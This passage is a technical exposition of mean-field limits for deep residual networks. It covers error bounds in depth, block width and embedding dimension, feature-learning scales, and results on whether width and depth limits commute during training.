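where $h_{k,i}$ and $b_{k,i}$ are the forward and backward states for example i after k training steps. These states solve mean ODEs whose coefficients depend on the distribution of $Z_k$ at every depth, so the ideal unit interacts with its own distribution, as in a McKean–Vlasov equation.

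Pair each real unit with an ideal one that has the same initial weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every unit, forward state and backward state up to step k stays within

$$C\Big(\frac1L+\kappa\,\frac{1+\sqrt{\log(kN/\delta)}}{\sqrt{LM}}\Big)$$

of its ideal counterpart, as long as this bound is small enough. The constant κ measures the spread of the initial weights, and C depends on D and on the total training time kη. The theorem requires φ and its derivative to be Lipschitz, the inputs to be bounded and the losses to have Lipschitz gradients. In the limit, the states are deterministic but the individual weights remain random.

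The product LM acts as an effective width. For a network with 100 blocks, ignoring constants and logarithms, the errors are:

| Units per block | Discretisation error, 1/L | Chizat's sampling error, 1/√(LM) | Earlier sampling error, 1/√M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The earlier bound is uninformative for M = 1. In the new bound, extra blocks reduce both errors, while extra units reduce only the sampling error. Chizat compares this with SGD, with 1/L corresponding to the step size and M to the batch size. For a fixed product LM, wider blocks allow more parallel computation but don't bring the network closer to its limit.

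In experiments with tanh perceptron blocks, 10 training examples and D = 10, the root-mean-square output error after 100 training steps closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM). Training was almost complete by then. For L = 100, the fitted formula gives an error of 0.024 with M = 1 and 0.004 with M = 100.

### Errors along the depth and over training

The proof first treats a single forward pass as if the LM real units were independent copies of the ideal one. The Euler approximation adds an error of order 1/L² in each block, or 1/L in total. Each block also multiplies the existing error by at most 1 + Λ/L, where Λ is a Lipschitz constant, so the total amplification is at most $e^\Lambda$.

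What remains is the sampling error, whose size in one block is of order 1/(L√M). Adding up the sizes over L blocks would give 1/√M, the rate in the earlier bound. Chizat adds the random vectors themselves before measuring their length. They are independent with mean zero, so their variances add up to

$$L\cdot\frac1{L^2M}=\frac1{LM}.$$

This argument comes from stochastic approximation, the theory of algorithms that follow a differential equation despite noise in every step.

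As in two-layer networks, the real units are no longer independent after the first training step. Let $\Delta_k$ be the largest distance between a real unit and its ideal partner after k steps, and let r = 1/L + 1/√(LM), leaving out logarithms. The forward and backward states are then off by at most a constant times $\Delta_k+r$, and the next update inherits this error:

$$\Delta_{k+1}\le(1+C\eta)\Delta_k+C\eta r,\qquad\Delta_0=0,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad\Delta_k\le r\,(e^{Ck\eta}-1).$$

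This is propagation of chaos by synchronous coupling, with the training step as time. The argument now uses Grönwall's inequality twice, once along the depth and once over training.

The argument works at every step only if the ideal weights remain sub-Gaussian and vary smoothly with depth, and Chizat proves both. After k steps, the sub-Gaussian constant has grown by at most a factor $e^{Ck\eta}$, and two ideal units that started with the same weights at depths s and s′ have weights that differ by at most $(e^{Ck\eta}-1)|s-s'|$. This answers the objection about independent weights, because the function that maps initial weights to trained weights changes smoothly with depth even though neighbouring blocks have unrelated initial weights.

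### The residual scale √D/(LM)

A perceptron block has no global Lipschitz constant, because φ multiplies v by a function of u. Chizat treats this block separately and also tracks how the error depends on D. The entries of u have standard deviation √D, so that u·h/D is of order one, and the entries of v have standard deviation β. The residual scale is β/(LM), the typical initial size of an outgoing weight including the prefactor.

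The features can change by an amount of order one during training if β is at most of order √D, but not if β is much larger. The backward signal that reaches u is q = v·b/D, which is initially of order β/√D. If u has learning rate $\eta_u$, the neuron's input u·h/D therefore changes at a speed of order $\eta_u\beta/\sqrt D$. The updates of u lower the loss at a rate of order $\eta_u\beta^2/D$, so $\eta_u$ can be at most of order $D/\beta^2$. The speed is then at most of order √D/β, which tends to zero if β is much larger than √D. In that case each block becomes linear in its weights, which Chizat calls the lazy ODE regime.

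The largest suitable residual scale is therefore √D/(LM). At smaller scales the features still change, but the network trains as if every v had started at zero, so two neurons in a block with the same initial u stay identical. At the critical scale, √D/(LM), they usually develop differently because their initial v affects training.

When M is proportional to D, the critical scale is of order 1/(L√D). Dey and co-authors had already proposed this scale for that case in a scheme called CompleteP, and found that transformers in this regime performed best in large-scale language modelling.

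Although v has entries of size √D at the critical scale, the expected values in the mean ODE stay bounded as D grows, because a single random number Y cannot correlate strongly with all the independent coordinates of v at once. The length of the vector E[vY] is at most $\beta\sqrt{\mathbb E[Y^2]}$, without the factor √D that a coordinate-by-coordinate estimate would add. Its typical entry is therefore at most of order β/√D, which is order one at the critical scale.

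With high probability, the error after a fixed number of steps is of order

$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac D{LM}}.$$

The theorem requires D and log L to be at most proportional to M. It also requires clipping, which bounds certain factors in the gradient. The update of u is proportional to σ′(u·h/D) q h. A small error e in u·h/D changes this update by about σ″ q e, and q has no upper bound. The mean square of the new error therefore involves E[q²e²], a type of product that also caused difficulty in the coupling proof. A higher moment of e can bound it, but each training step then requires more moments of the previous error. Clipping q avoids the need for these extra moments. If only the update of u is clipped, and not the backward pass, Chizat needs the stronger condition that D² be at most proportional to M.

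In 2,100 trained networks with L and M up to 200 and D up to 100, the errors matched the predicted rate as long as D/(LM) was not too large, but could be much bigger at larger ratios. Chizat believes no comparable bound on the expected error is possible without stronger clipping, because in very rare networks the errors grow catastrophically through the layers.

### Letting the embedding dimension grow

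The mean ODE still has D coordinates. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that its solution has its own limit as D grows, which adds an error of order 1/√D after a fixed number of training steps. The total error is of order

$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac D{LM}}+\frac1{\sqrt D}.$$

A larger D reduces the last term but increases the second. Ignoring constants, the three terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.03 when L = 100 and M = D = 1,000.

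The difficulty is that the initial weights now enter through sums of D terms divided by √D, the scaling of the central limit theorem. To see how the proof handles them, take one training example and write u = √D U + Δu and v = √D V + Δv, where U and V have independent coordinates with mean zero and variance 1. Let $h_k$ and $b_k$ be the states after k training steps at some fixed depth, write ⟨h, h′⟩ for the average of the products of their coordinates, and define

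$$S_k=\frac1{\sqrt D}\sum_{d=1}^DU_dh_{k,d},\qquad T_k=\frac1{\sqrt D}\sum_{d=1}^DV_db_{k,d}.$$

The first training step gives

$$\Delta u=-\eta\,\sigma'(S_0)\,T_0\,h_0,\qquad\Delta v=-\eta\,\sigma(S_0)\,b_0,$$

so the neuron's next input is

$$P_1=S_1-\eta\,\sigma'(S_0)\,T_0\,\langle h_0,h_1\rangle.$$

So far, a neuron's $2D$ initial weights have affected its training only through $S_0$, $T_0$ and $S_1$. Each later training step adds two more such numbers, and the initial weights still affect training only through these numbers. Chaintron and co-authors call the function that maps them to the weight updates the skeleton map. As $D$ grows, the numbers become jointly Gaussian and the averages ⟨·,·⟩ lose their randomness.

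Coordinate d of the next forward pass obeys

$$\frac{dh_{1,d}}{ds}=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(P_1)\,(\sqrt D\,V_d+\Delta v_d)\big],$$

with the embedding matrices held fixed. The factor √D looks dangerous. If $V_d$ were independent of $P_1$, this part would vanish, but $P_1$ contains $T_0$, which contains $V_d\,b_{0,d}/\sqrt D$. The cavity method, which comes from the physics of disordered materials, removes this one small contribution and adds its effect back to first order. What remains without it has expected value zero. The correction is

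$$\sqrt D\;\mathbb E\Big[V_d\,\sigma'(P_1)\,\frac{\partial P_1}{\partial T_0}\,\frac{V_d\,b_{0,d}}{\sqrt D}\Big]\approx-\eta\,\langle h_0,h_1\rangle\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(P_1)\sigma'(S_0)\big]\,b_{0,d}.$$

The two factors of √D cancel. Together with the contribution of $\Delta v_d$, the limit is

$$\frac{dh_{1,d}}{ds}=-\eta\Big(\langle h_0,h_1\rangle\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(P_1)\sigma'(S_0)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\sigma(P_1)\sigma(S_0)\big]\Big)b_{0,d}.$$

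The first term corresponds to the transposed-matrix correction in μP. The backward pass uses v to update u, and the next forward pass uses v again. This dependence remains when L, M and D all go to infinity.

Every coordinate d of the state obeys the same equation, and the coordinates differ only in their rows of the embedding matrices. The coordinates therefore become independent copies of one random process. So propagation of chaos applies to them as well as to the units, while the network's output becomes deterministic.

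### Conditions, tests and transformers

The theorem assumes sub-Gaussian internal weights, an activation with five bounded derivatives, and embedding matrices with independent, identically distributed sub-Gaussian rows. Entries within a row may depend on each other, and the input and output matrices may be equal. For the large-D part of the limit, the error bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for any δ above $e^{-D}$. If the entries of the embedding matrices are bounded, there is no lower limit on δ, and the mean-square error is at most of order 1/D. This mean-square bound applies only to the mean ODE, not to the finite-depth network. The constants grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps, and the written proof covers a single training example.

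Chaintron and colleagues tested the rates on tanh networks with 50 blocks after 15 training steps. They used a network with M = D = 2,000 to approximate the limit, and the error of the last hidden state depended on M and D as predicted. For networks without a nonlinear activation, they could compute the limit itself, and the error again scaled as predicted.

In the experiments, the output was more accurate than the theorem guarantees, because the output matrix averages over the D coordinates and cancels part of the random error. The measured errors fit a rate of 1/L + D/(LM) + 1/√D, which remains a conjecture. If it is correct, the best shape for a network with P parameters has L proportional to $P^{1/5}$ and both M and D proportional to $P^{2/5}$, so width should grow like the square of depth. The error is then of order $P^{-1/5}$.

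The large-D theorem covers two-layer perceptron blocks. The argument extends formally to attention heads whose key–query dimension, the number of coordinates they use to compare words, stays bounded. Such a head depends on the state through a fixed number of projections, just as a neuron depends on it through one. In the Llama 3.1 models, this dimension is 128 at every model size. Alternating attention and perceptron blocks produces a mean ODE whose right side is half the sum of the two averages. The analysis omits the normalisation layers that most transformers contain.

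### Gradient descent on a Gaussian mean ODE

The limit equations from the cavity method depend on the whole training history, like those of DMFT. In autumn 2026, Chaintron and colleagues showed that this dependence is unnecessary for residual networks with perceptron blocks, where the limit is ordinary gradient descent on a mean ODE with Gaussian initial weights.

The activation acts only on projections u·h of the state h, and the distribution of a Gaussian vector u does not change under rotations. The random internal weights therefore have no preferred direction in the D-dimensional space. Because of this symmetry, the state in the mean ODE never leaves the subspace spanned by the columns of the input and output embedding matrices. With $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, this subspace has at most $d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}}$ dimensions, however large D is. For CIFAR-10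 images, this bound is 3,072 + 10 = 3,082. Increasing D only brings the random embeddings closer to distortion-free inclusions of the input and output spaces.

The DMFT equations follow from this description by Gaussian integration by parts. For a standard Gaussian V,

$$\mathbb E[V\,\Phi(V)]=\mathbb E[\Phi'(V)].$$

Eliminating the initial weights with this identity introduces response terms that depend on earlier training steps. Keeping the initial weights avoids this dependence and preserves the structure of gradient descent. Non-Gaussian initial weights lead to the same limit under additional smoothness conditions.

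The new theorem also drops the clipping and the requirement that M be at least proportional to D. It allows even M = 1, as long as D is much smaller than LM, up to logarithms. In such narrow networks, the typical amplification by a single block's matrices grows with D, so the proof groups neighbouring blocks to restore a uniform bound. Chaintron and colleagues had considered this idea but expected it to be difficult. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the complete argument from one prompt.

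Without clipping, the proof uses higher moments at each successive training step. The initial weights are sub-Gaussian, so the p-th root of their p-th moment is of order √p, and the ideal weights keep this property for any fixed number of steps. Using higher moments introduces a power of a logarithm into the sampling error, with an exponent that increases with the number of steps.

The error bound no longer depends on the number of examples, inputs or outputs. It depends on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of a covariance matrix built from the data and the initial output embedding. The term for finite D becomes

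$$\min_r\Big\{\Big(\sum_{j>r}\lambda_j\Big)^{1/2}+\sqrt{\frac rD}\Big\},$$

up to logarithms. An embedding of limited dimension can represent only the first r directions accurately, and the remaining eigenvalues measure what it loses. In a test on CIFAR-10, the eigenvalues decreased like $j^{-1.65}$. A sharper version of the bound predicts that the hidden-state error should then fall like $D^{-0.325}$, and the measured exponent after ten training steps was −0.341. The output error fell faster, with exponent −0.473, probably because ten steps are too few for the weaker directions to affect the prediction.

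### Whether width or depth grows first

For residual networks with 1/L scaling, if M is proportional to D and the data are fixed, these error bounds are of order 1/√L + 1/√D. They vanish as L and D both grow, so the limit is the same regardless of the order or relative speed at which L and D grow.

A common alternative multiplies the blocks by 1/√L. The sum of L independent random contributions is then of order one, so the randomness does not average out along the depth. At initialization, the state follows a stochastic differential equation driven by Brownian motion. Ruijia Zhang and Soufiane Hayou, in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, studied this scaling for

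$$h^\ell=h^{\ell-1}+\frac1{\sqrt L}W_\ell h^{\ell-1},\qquad f=\frac1n\,\xi\cdot h^L,$$

where each $W_\ell$ is an n × n matrix of independent Gaussians with variance 1/n. They kept the input and output weights fixed and trained on one example with target y. After one gradient step, the output converges in probability to

$$\eta\,y\,q_0\,e$$

as n and L grow in any order, where $q_0$ is the mean square of the input's coordinates and e ≈ 2.718. Yet for every fixed width, the mean square of the output goes to infinity with the depth. Very rare networks take such large first steps that they dominate the average. Convergence in probability still holds after any fixed number of steps. If clipping limits the size of each step, the root-mean-square error is of order 1/√n + 1/√L.

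This supports Chizat's suspicion about expected errors, though for a different scaling. A high-probability bound need not cover the rare networks, but bounding moments requires either excluding them by clipping or taking the limits in a suitable order.

Yao, Wu and Gao, in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, let the width grow first and then the depth. They use the same 1/√L scaling, blocks with one weight matrix and a nonlinear activation, and SGD on one example at a time. They study the dependence between the forward and backward passes, which arises because the backward pass reuses each matrix in transposed form. Before training, replacing the transposed matrices with independent copies changes each coordinate of the backward signal by an amount whose mean square is of order 1/n, uniformly in the depth. During training, part of the dependence remains at infinite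 width, as in μP. They find that it contributes only order 1/L² per block, compared with 1/L for the main effect of training, so its total over L blocks vanishes as L grows. Under nondegeneracy conditions, they prove convergence to a system with independent backward weights.

Their moment bounds start from Gaussian weights and measure the effect of the dependence by its mean square, which decays like 1/L² during training. Sending the width to infinity first avoids the rare networks that make the mean square diverge at fixed width. Chizat's bounds instead use a sub-Gaussian assumption and apply at finite L and M, but they hold only with high probability.

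In their CIFAR-10 experiments with width 128, training with independent backward weights gave nearly the same loss curves as ordinary training, even at moderate depth. However, the linear network shows that the dependence doesn't always fade. Its output after one step is ηy times an average over depth of two factors. The first is the mean square of the forward state, $q_0e^s$ at depth s. The second is the average product of two backward signals, one from the actual weights and one used in the update. If both use the same weights, this product is $e^{1-s}$, and the two factors always multiply to $q_0e$, which gives Zhang and Hayou's result. If the update uses independent copies, the signals have only the output weights in common and the average product is 1. The output is then

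$$\eta\,y\,q_0\int_0^1e^s\,ds=\eta\,y\,q_0\,(e-1),$$

or about 1.72 instead of 2.72 for $\eta yq_0=1$. In this network, the dependence accounts for more than a third of the first change in the output, even at infinite width and depth. The nondegeneracy conditions of Yao, Wu and Gao may exclude this case, but similar loss curves are not enough to show that the dependence is negligible, because networks that learn at different speeds can still reach similar losses.
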